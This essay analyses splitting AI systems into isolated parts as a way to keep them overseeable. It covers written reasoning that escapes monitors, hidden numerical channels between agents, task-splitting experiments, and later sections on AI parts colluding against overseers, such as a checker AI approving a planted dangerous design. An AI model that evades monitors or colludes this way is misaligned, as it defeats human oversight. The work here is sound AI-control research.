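So a developer can get more faithful reasoning without splitting the work. But this kind of training leaves the user's opinion in the context and relies on the model to reveal how that opinion affected its answer. Factored decomposition removes the opinion from the runs that look up the facts, and a developer could reasonably use both methods.

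### Thinking that never becomes text

Messages between parts don't show what happens inside each part, where models can do more and more without writing anything down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, and expects more intelligent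 models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Supporters of partition can reply that each step should be smaller, so that people can check the answer without inspecting the reasoning. If a model is asked when The Shins formed and answers 1996, an auditor can look up the date without knowing how the model arrived at it. A model given only the band's name also has very little to scheme about, even if it can reason well without writing its reasoning down.

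I find this reply convincing for facts and calculations, but it also means that the right size for a step changes as models improve. A designer might once have given each part a task that would take a student half an hour, expecting the model to need to write out its working, which a monitor could read. With GPT-6 Astra, the monitor might see only the answer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning grows as their base models improve. Designers would need that figure to choose a step size.

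The reply is weaker for questions of judgement. Nobody can look up whether a contract is fair or whether a candidate would fit a team, and splitting such a question may only produce smaller judgements that are equally hard to check. A readable answer can also contain information its reader doesn't notice. The loan summaries in the MONA experiment were in plain English, yet their tone conveyed the applicant's nationality. Smaller steps also cost more, which limits how far a designer can take this approach.

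### Messages without words

The next difficulty is that communicating in text takes extra computation. One model has to generate each message token by token, and another has to process all of it again. Both models already represent their work as numbers, so engineers have an obvious reason to pass those numbers directly instead of using text.

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it reads, every layer computes a *key*, which helps the model find that token when it becomes relevant, and a *value*, the information the model then takes from it. The model stores these in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. What the model writes next depends on this cache and not on the text that produced it, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on this. If an engineer copies the cache from one run into another run of the same model, the second run continues as if it had done the first run's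 reading and reasoning itself. Researchers call this transfer *latent communication*.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system that uses words only at the end. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in a row. An ordinary model picks a token at each step and takes it as its next input. Here the planner instead takes the numbers from its own last layer, after a small correction that makes them resemble normal input, and continues like this for up to 80 steps. The system then puts the planner's cache in front of the critic's, in every layer $l$:

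$$K_{\text{critic}}^{(l)} \leftarrow \left[K_{\text{planner}}^{(l)};\, K_{\text{critic}}^{(l)}\right], \qquad V_{\text{critic}}^{(l)} \leftarrow \left[V_{\text{planner}}^{(l)};\, V_{\text{critic}}^{(l)}\right]$$

$K$ and $V$ are the keys and values. The critic then does its own silent steps and passes everything to the refiner in the same way. Only the solver writes an answer. The method requires no training. Across nine benchmarks and five open models, it improved accuracy by up to 14.6%, produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran at least four times as fast as agents that exchanged text.

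An auditor of this system would find a question, an answer and three blocks of numbers between them. The system would also lose its limits on channel capacity. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits per number, passes on about 1.2 million bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for the token itself. Most of those bits are probably useless to the receiver, but nobody knows how to tell which ones.

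Other groups report similar gains. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) cuts the wait for the receiving model's first token by a factor of up to 12.2 compared with text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) transfers caches between different models. In tests where the receiver doesn't see the sender's material, this method outperforms text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

The gains are less solid than they appear from these figures. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveyed 18 methods and did not find them generally better than text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study in which the numerical channel matched text but never beat it, and states that every deployed system of this kind still uses text.

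It is also hard to find out what information the numbers carry. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the sender's message with one it had produced for a different problem. With one small model, the original messages raised the score on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points, and the replacements still raised it by 8.33. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on the sender's work on the problem being solved. Anyone reading the log would notice if a text message were about the wrong problem, but it took a controlled experiment to find out how much the content of these messages mattered.

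Designers can simply refuse to use such channels. The methods require access to the internals of both models, so a subagent that can only call a model over the internet can't set one up on its own. Designers can also run neighbouring subagents on unrelated models. When Deng and colleagues tried to share internal states between different model families, the receiver did no better in any attempt than it did without the message. This protection may not last, since Liu describes a method that shares state between different families by feeding one model's state into another as if it were an image.

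However, the companies that build the largest models have full access to them and pay for the most computation, so they are able to switch to numerical messages and have good reason to. For systems that people need to audit, Liu suggests a hybrid in which a short readable text accompanies a numerical message that carries the detail. This would need some guarantee that the two agree. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals whether someone has altered a cache on its way between agents, but an unaltered cache can still contain something quite different from the text beside it. I think the hybrid gives up too much oversight for a system that was divided to make it easier to oversee. The owners of such a system should use text-only channels and accept that it will run more slowly.

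### Complete logs and unexplained failures

Even if every message is in plain English and the harness saves them all, somebody still has to work out what went wrong. Suppose the invoice company adds a purchasing agent and later pays twice for the same forty chairs. The log shows that a warehouse agent recorded "second delivery expected", meaning the chairs would arrive in two loads. The purchasing agent took this to mean a second order and opened one. The supplier had sent a reminder, which the reader copied correctly, and the checker found an open order with the right amount. Each message made sense given what its sender knew, and it isn't obvious which part to fix.

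In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could use logs to trace failures in multi-agent systems. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems, and people marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, roughly the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. The method that was best at finding agents identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

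Those models are now well out of date, and current ones probably do better, but the gap between the two figures is still informative. An agent in a long conversation may take dozens of steps, so knowing that it was at fault leaves most of the search to do. If each run does one small job and ends, finding the faulty run nearly identifies the faulty step. A strictly partitioned system should therefore be easier to diagnose than the ones in this study, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

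Some failures involve more than one agent. Zhang and Emu describe a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues compiled in 2025 from more than 1,600 logs. One of its three main groups is misalignment between agents, as in the case of the chairs. Zhang and Emu also describe work by Huang and colleagues on agents that discuss a question before they vote. Discussion can bring the agents to the same answer, and a system that counts votes then wrongly treats their agreement as evidence. A person who reads five matching answers in a log could easily make the same mistake.

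Hyland and colleagues accept that many agents may be harder to predict than one model, and that assigning blame among them is hard. But they argue that partition changes the level at which people need to understand the system. Researchers struggle to match a large model's internal activity to ideas people recognise, whereas auditors can read messages and logs directly. A partitioned system may therefore be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable". They add that the parts must communicate only through channels people can read, and that someone must watch those channels for manipulation, collusion and gradual changes in the parts' goals.

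Being able to govern a system is useful even when nobody can fully explain it. The furniture buyers can replace the free-text delivery note with a form, or require a person to approve any order that duplicates a recent one. They can do either without settling whether the warehouse or the purchasing agent was to blame.

Engineers can also find the responsible part by changing something and observing what follows, as Hyland and colleagues suggest. This is much easier if every run starts from the same saved state and the harness has recorded everything the run received. For example, an engineer can change "second delivery expected" to "20 of 40 chairs delivered", rerun the later steps and see whether the second order disappears. This tests directly whether a step was decisive, whereas the models in Shaokun Zhang's study had to judge this from the log. Engineers can run the same experiment on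 an unpartitioned agent, but each of its steps can draw on the whole context, so it is harder to tell which piece of information made the difference.

The reply is weakest when there are many messages. A company that handles 1,000 invoices a day would produce at least 2,000 messages between the three original parts, and no clerk will read them all. Another language model could read them, but then the company has to trust that model. Reading a random 1% would, within a few days, catch a fault that affects every tenth invoice, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that happens once. The typed forms help because ordinary software can sort them by amount, supplier or date. A clerk could read the full trail behind every payment above $10,000 and every first payment to a new supplier, and rely on the random sample for the rest.

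## Whether hard tasks can be split, and what splitting costs

All four claimed benefits depend on finding a good way to divide the work. Paying an invoice is easy to divide because accountants worked out the steps long ago. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for inventing a drug or finding out why a large program crashes once a week. Sceptics doubt that such work can be divided into small, self-contained pieces, and they expect a system that divides it anyway to perform worse than one that doesn't.

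### The sceptics' case

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the first objection in 2022, in an essay he described as an uncharitable rant rather than his considered view. He called factored cognition an infinite bureaucracy, and he thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people could predict how it would go.

Businesses have had strong financial reasons to divide intellectual work for centuries, and Wentworth thinks they still do it badly. For example, he would expect a business owner who is also an expert in contracts to draft a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. He had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers. In his view, good interfaces between people are scarce, so finding a workable division is a large part of the problem. He complained that two encouraging papers had avoided this part by picking tasks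 that divide easily and specifying the division by hand.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than one, but they have to explain things to one another constantly, until they all understand much of the whole task. In the commenter's account, the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, but a subagent given information only about lasers would keep trying to improve the laser. Similarly, a chip problem sometimes goes away when somebody realises that the customer's real requirement was slightly different.

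In 2019 Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own essay as an example. He had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing, and he revised that impression as he went. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays.

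Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might contain modules, but he objected to requiring modules whose roles and messages people can understand. Developers were already getting better results by letting a network learn its own internal structure than by designing one, and he expected systems with a designed structure to be very uncompetitive. If many services needed the same mental faculties, merging the services would also be more efficient.

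### Copies that share a goal

Several people replied to Wentworth that a company is a poor model for a system of AI parts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out that economists attribute most of the waste in firms to the differing interests of the people in them, but copies of one model could share a goal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that engineers can develop one elaborate set of procedures and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted Shah's point and thought researchers should test it on people right away.

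He didn't accept that a shared goal removes the difficulty. The startups he had worked for had about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. When a project fails, somebody has to work out which part went wrong, which is hard even when everyone is honest. Another commenter described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating what each person could do, until they put a price on infection risk and let everyone pay for the risks they took. They had lacked information about how much each outing mattered to the others.

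Shah also argued that human bureaucracies are too small to give much idea of what a vast organisation of AI agents would be like. If each agent can ask two sub-questions, and developers repeatedly train a new model to imitate the whole arrangement, then 100 rounds approximate an organisation of $2^{100}$ agents. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wentworth and Shah disagreed less about small groups. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he does alone, and Shah thought the same of small teams in general. But Wentworth pictured his copies sitting together and talking freely, which a partitioned system doesn't allow.

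### Programming in ten-minute turns

Wentworth's favourite evidence was an experiment by Ought, the group behind factored cognition. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take some insight and a program to solve. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer.

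The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the 20 to 90 minutes one player would have needed alone. But effort varied widely between problems. Only 25 attracted more than five players, and one attracted 41.

Those 41 players worked for almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made good progress but never found one faulty line of code, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it. Their answer to another problem was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled using a whole turn to read a ten-page document. The same participant got furthest when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which doesn't require understanding the wider problem. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were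 mostly useless, and that problems were solved when one person ignored them and did everything alone.

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these than people working alone. It hadn't run a proper comparison of the two, and its players might have improved with practice. Shah had predicted the failure before anyone played. For one hard problem, he expected ten-minute turns to slow the work more than fiftyfold, to over 250 hours or 1,500 turns. He would have been considerably more hopeful with 30 minutes per person.

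The relay mainly tested short lives. Every player could see the whole problem and all the notes, so the results have little bearing on restricted communication. They also apply only partly to language models. Reading used up much of each player's turn, whereas a model can read ten pages in seconds. A model also needs no practice at a procedure that its prompt spells out. Current models can solve many 90-minute programming problems in a single run, so nobody would need to split the ones used in the relay.

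The faulty line of code is more worrying for models. A subagent without the time or information to check the work it inherits will build on any mistake in it. The obvious remedy is to check each step before another subagent builds on it.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this on the largest scale so far. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In a single run, leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

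The researchers gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each run received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, both of which the harness passed to the next run. Twenty disks can stand on three pegs in $3^{20}$ ways, so describing a position takes only about 32 bits.

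At least three runs voted on every move, and the harness kept collecting votes until one answer led every other by $k$. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a model that rambles over a simple move has usually become confused. If only two answers compete, and each vote is independently right with probability $p$, the wrong answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

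When $p$ is 0.99, the fraction inside the brackets is 99, so raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead ($k$) | Chance of an error per step | Expected errors in a million steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 64% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 1% |

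In the real run, single votes were wrong roughly once in a thousand, and a lead of three votes was enough for the system to make all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Mistakes clustered on a few moves for no obvious reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but discarding suspicious answers kept these clusters under control.

Tiny steps also keep down the cost of voting. If each run made $m$ moves instead of one, two runs would have to get all $m$ right before their votes matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the cost by about $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the chance of getting one move right. With $p$ at 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per run and about 23,000 for 1,000.

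The result is good evidence that a very long chain of small, memoryless parts can be reliable. It does little to answer Wentworth's objection, because the researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt and no run had to work out how to divide the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight from execution, say they tested only execution, and leave open how to find good divisions. *LEAD* (2026) tries the same one-step-per-run method on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and its prompts also contain solution strategies.

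The puzzle suits the method in other ways. A 32-bit position contains everything the next run needs, and correct answers always match exactly, so ordinary software can count the votes. Two good drafts of a legal argument would almost never match word for word. Voting also makes a correct result less likely when most votes are wrong. If a model gets a hard step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%.

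Meyerson and colleagues have begun work on a more general version, in which some agents propose ways to divide a task and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But schools already teach a way to divide that task, so it isn't yet the kind of problem that worries the sceptics.

### One agent against several

The drawbacks of splitting are easier to measure on ordinary work, by giving the same tasks and the same budget to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* for 260 combinations of task, model and layout, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested four kinds of team: independent agents that never communicate and whose answers the system joins, a hub, an open network whose agents debate, and a hybrid that adds some direct messages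 to a hub.

| Work | One agent's score | Best team's score | Relative change across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
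| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was almost zero (−0.3%), but there was a large gain in finance and a large loss in planning. In finance, one agent could study the news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent did these jobs in turn and didn't have room to do any of them thoroughly.

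The Minecraft tasks were short chains in which each step depended on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In the team version, a hub assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The team used up its budget on messages.

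Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well, and adding agents tended to make results worse once the single agent scored above about 45%. This was the study's most robust pattern, although the individual bug-fixing and command-line results are quite uncertain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

The teams needed more turns than a single agent, which took 7.2 on average. An independent team took 11.4, an open network 26.1, a hub 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Kim and colleagues also report that a hub achieved about a third as much success per token as a single agent, and a hybrid about a fifth. These token figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that every layout had the same total token budget, so the turn counts are a safer guide. The researchers estimate from the trend that a team of ten would need about 157 turns. The Towers of Hanoi system avoided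 this growth because each run passed its result to only one other run.

Part of the benefit of the extra turns is error checking. Kim and colleagues sorted the mistakes into groups, building on Cemri and colleagues' 2025 catalogue of failures. Agents working alone left out a necessary fact or earlier result in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a hub reduced this to 8.3%. Teams also made mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or doing another agent's job. These affected 1.8% of cases with a hub and 12.4% with the more complicated hybrid.

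*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the amount of reasoning more tightly. It gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team 38.8%. With 10,000, they were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%, but the pipeline, in which each worker passes a message to the next, reached only 38.7%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

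Tran and Kiela offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team computes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising a document can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader would therefore always do at least as well with the original.

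A long or confusing context can make a fact hard for a real model to use even when the fact is there. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the pipeline overtook the single agent. Splitting can therefore be worthwhile when the material is messy enough, but the pipeline did not overtake the single agent when they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to everyday mess.

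### The price of restricted messages

These comparisons mostly measure the disadvantages of using several agents, because most of the teams shared the whole task and could send messages in ordinary language. Partition adds a second disadvantage by limiting what the agents know and can tell one another.

The independent teams, whose agents could not communicate, are the main exception. Across all six kinds of work in Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, a team with a hub 46.3% and an independent team 37.0%. On average, then, using several agents barely lowered the success rate as long as they could communicate, but independent teams scored about nine points below teams with a hub. The independent teams also had nobody to compare or correct their answers, so some of that gap may come from missing supervision rather than missing information.

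A better test gives each agent facts that the others lack. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel. The agents must pool these facts to see that they should choose North Hill, which still has a driveway.

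Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups that had to pool their facts did so only 30.1% of the time, even though they could discuss the problem freely. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew and tended to base their choice on facts they all already knew. Larger groups did worse. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, with 38.5% correct after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

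A well-designed partitioned system would probably lose less than the 50 points lost here, because nobody told these agents that their information differed. An engineer who divides a task knows which subagent has which facts and can require each one to report them. Li and colleagues found that a simple communication procedure improved results substantially. Wentworth's problem still applies when the engineer can't tell in advance which facts will matter.

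Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, went on to limit the messages themselves. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew a product's specifications. When each agent reported only the probability that the two matched, the combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When they sent the specifications, it was right in all 60. The probabilities were accurate but left out the facts needed to settle the question. For example, if an order calls for one of two equally common connectors, an agent that sees only the order will always report a 50% chance of a match.

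In another task, one agent had a table of yes-or-no decisions and the other needed a single entry. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent had to send information without knowing the question, and all 100 when the second agent could ask first. For a table of 1,024 entries, a question takes 10 bits and the reply takes 1, while sending the whole table takes 1,024. A designer can therefore make channels much narrower by letting parts ask questions, but each question needs a channel back to the part that answers it. In the invoice system, that would give the checker a way to influence the reader.

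The format of a message matters as well as its length. When Chu and Shen packed tables of up to 64 entries into a compact code, the whole table fitted within the limit and asking first brought no further advantage. With the largest tables, the reader received every entry but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers gave it more room to think. This weakens the argument from Tran and Kiela's inequality, because a short, relevant message can be easier to use than a complete one.

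Other studies broadly agree. *CollabSim* (2026) finds that agents generally cooperate and coordinate less with less bandwidth, although they partly compensate in some tasks. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learning games together largely kept their performance with smaller messages but learned more slowly in a harder game. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), messages helped when an agent's own view lacked useful context and had mixed effects otherwise. Longer messages also use up the budget and the receiver's context. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) includes this trade-off in a mathematical model of a team.

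Experiments on faithful reasoning and prompt injection provide some of the clearest measurements of how splitting affects performance. Isolating the sub-questions lowered the score of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, and separating instructions from data lowered scores by 3.2 points in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. These losses are fairly small, but they come from short factual questions and from routine work that people had already decided how to divide. The effect of restricted communication on performance in long, open-ended work remains largely unmeasured.

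### What competition does to a costly safeguard

A developer who accepts such a drawback has to compete with others who don't. Peter McCluskey, another reader of Drexler, considered an AI search for a cancer cure in which people check that each smaller goal is safe. He guessed that the checking might delay the cure by hours or months compared with using a unified agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use the unified agent, but this one came close enough to unsettle him. Ngo expected similar pressure to remove people from the process. For example, a company has little reason to keep a human chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice.

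The economist Robin Hanson replied to both in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow into the one main monopolist per industry that Marx and Engels expected. Firms tend to do work themselves when it must be closely coordinated with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and they buy the rest from others. Hanson thinks AI services would follow the same pattern, and he doubts that very large AI systems would have little internal structure.

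Hanson's reply makes it plausible that much AI work will stay divided. It applies less well to the hardest work, because a task that is hard to specify in a contract will usually be hard to fit into a typed form too. An AI product can also be highly modular while giving every module access to all the information, so market pressure might preserve the modules but remove the restrictions on communication between them.

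If teams help least where a single agent already does well, better models will give developers less reason to split tasks for the sake of performance. When Tran and Kiela compared successive Gemini models, the single agent stayed level with the pipeline or slightly ahead. But splitting tasks safely may also sacrifice less performance as models improve, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests lost the least when the researchers restricted their messages.

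A company that would lose its own money to a fraudulent payment has good reason to accept some delay and expense from partition. It has much less reason when most of the harm would fall on other people, and it would then probably keep a slow or expensive form of partition only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on it.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

None of these studies changes one restriction at a time on hard work that nobody has yet divided. An experiment could do so by giving the same model, tools and total budget to four systems:

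1. An unpartitioned agent with all the information.
2. Several agents that all have the full information and can exchange messages of any length.
3. The same agents, each with only the information for its own piece, still free to exchange messages of any length.
4. The same divided agents with typed messages, at limits of perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits.

The drop in performance from the first system to the second comes from using several agents. The next drop comes from dividing the information among them, and the last from restricting how much they can communicate. Researchers would have to measure both the size of each message and the number of messages sent over the whole task.

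The tasks should take a skilled person days and come from fields such as research or the repair of large programs, where the right division isn't known beforehand. The systems would have to find their own divisions within the budget. If people designed the divisions, the researchers should count the hours those people spent. Otherwise the results would leave out the work of dividing the task, as happened with the Towers of Hanoi.

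Researchers should also take over one part of each system, as Fokou did with Parallax, and measure how much damage that part can do at each message limit. If the divided systems could finish most of the tasks for two or three times the cost, under limits tight enough to contain the damage, the sceptics' case would be much weaker. If they needed thousands of free-text messages to make any progress, Wentworth would be right about the work that matters most. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the extra cost is rising or falling.

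## Whether the parts will work together against their overseers

Even if designers can split a hard task with tolerable drawbacks, they will often rely on one part to catch another's errors or misbehaviour. Ordinary software can do the checking in the invoice system, but harder work needs a more capable checker, such as a model that reviews another model's code for hidden flaws. A misaligned reviewer might notice a flaw that the coder planted and approve the code anyway, in which case splitting the work between them would provide no protection.

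Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, expects very capable systems to cooperate against people, whatever roles their designers assign them. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this by arranging the systems well.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines 20 superintelligent systems with 20 different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. A deal is only worth making if each side can tell that the other will keep it. Superintelligences might be able to tell this by reasoning about one another's code, but people can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't take part in the deal.

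In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants as many paperclips as possible checks designs made by another AI, which secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, both get more of what they want when the designer submits a dangerous design and the checker approves it than when they do their jobs. In another version, which needs no such commitment, the designer hides a program for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between them.

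Giving the systems conflicting goals wouldn't necessarily help. Two AIs that disagree about how to use the universe may both prefer an even chance of controlling it to being switched off. To rule out any bargain, each would have to count the other's gain as an equal loss to itself, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build such a pair with present methods.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on superhuman reasoning. Its example is rival colonial powers, which had a long history of war but still made deals at the expense of the people whose land they wanted. The essay argues that powerful parties can talk to one another much faster and more often than they can talk to weaker ones, so their negotiations leave out the weaker side's interests. This version of the argument is less convincing for a partitioned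 system, because its designers choose who can talk to whom. They can limit each part to filling in a narrow form when it contacts its neighbour, but let it write freely to a person. A commenter on the essay also objected that some AIs would probably be partly aligned with people and might side with humanity against the rest.

### A truce between thieves

Collusion is hard to rule out because blocking one way to collude tends to leave others open. Christiano (2015), in *On heterogeneous objectives*, illustrates this with two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. The other agent can stop the theft, in which case it gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. Since stopping a theft always earns a point, it seems that neither agent would get away with one. But if both try to steal, the day's scores are as follows.

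| | B lets A steal | B stops A |
|---|---|---|
| A lets B steal | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| A stops B | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Each agent scores higher by stopping the other's theft, whatever the other does, but both score higher if neither stops the other than if both do. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The agents could escape it with a binding promise: "I will stop your theft only if you stop mine."

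Suppose the designers make binding promises impossible. The agents still meet again tomorrow, so each has something to lose by breaking a truce. Let $\gamma$ be the weight an agent gives to each day's reward relative to the day before. Keeping the truce is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Breaking it earns 2 points today and, if nobody dares to steal again, nothing afterwards. The truce therefore holds when

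$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ge 2, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

An agent has a reason to keep colluding if it values reward in the next round at least half as much as reward now. That reason disappears if the agent cares only about its immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$), which is another argument for myopic training.

The designers could also let the agents meet only once. Even then, the agents might coordinate by reading each other's reasoning, by using anything they can observe about each other as a signal, or by predicting each other because they think alike. Christiano didn't know whether there were other ways to coordinate.

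He still wasn't convinced that collusion was inevitable. Ordinary training adjusts a model to act better in the situations it meets, and it doesn't obviously teach the model to bring about better situations for itself. For an idealised version of the standard training method, a theorem makes this fairly precise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_i(B_i), B_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f'(B_i), B_i) + R(n)$$

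Here $B_i$ is the situation in round $i$, $f_i$ is the model at that point in training, $\ell$ is the penalty for its action, and $f'$ is any fixed alternative model. The remainder $R(n)$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $n$, so in the long run the trained model does about as well as any fixed alternative would have done in the same situations. A model that lets thefts pass does worse than one that stops them, so training should teach the model to stop thefts, even though this ends a profitable truce.

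Christiano pointed out that the theorem assumes a series of small improvements leads to the best model, which isn't generally true of neural networks. He also noted that training might produce a model with long-term goals of its own, which could collude to further them. He thought splitting decisions into small pieces would make collusion less likely, because each decision would in effect come from a separate agent, and an agent that makes one small decision has little opportunity to make promises or maintain a truce.

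### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler thinks that collusion depends on circumstances and that designers control most of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates six pairs of conditions from his 2019 report. The reasons in the last column follow from ordinary game theory.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Why it has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
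| Number | Few parts | Many parts | More parts have to join in or keep quiet |
| Sensitivity to defectors | The plot works even if some parts refuse | One refusal ruins the plot | A single honest part is then enough |
| Diversity | Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Dissimilar parts are less likely to reach the same decision |
| Communication | Any part can reach any other | Information moves through a few limited channels | Parts can't easily propose a plan, bargain over it or share new facts |
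| Repetition | The same parts meet repeatedly and see what the others did | Each part decides once and sees little | Nobody can reward loyalty or punish betrayal later |
| Shared knowledge | Every part knows all of the above | Parts know little about their circumstances | A part can't tell whether the others would join, so joining is risky |

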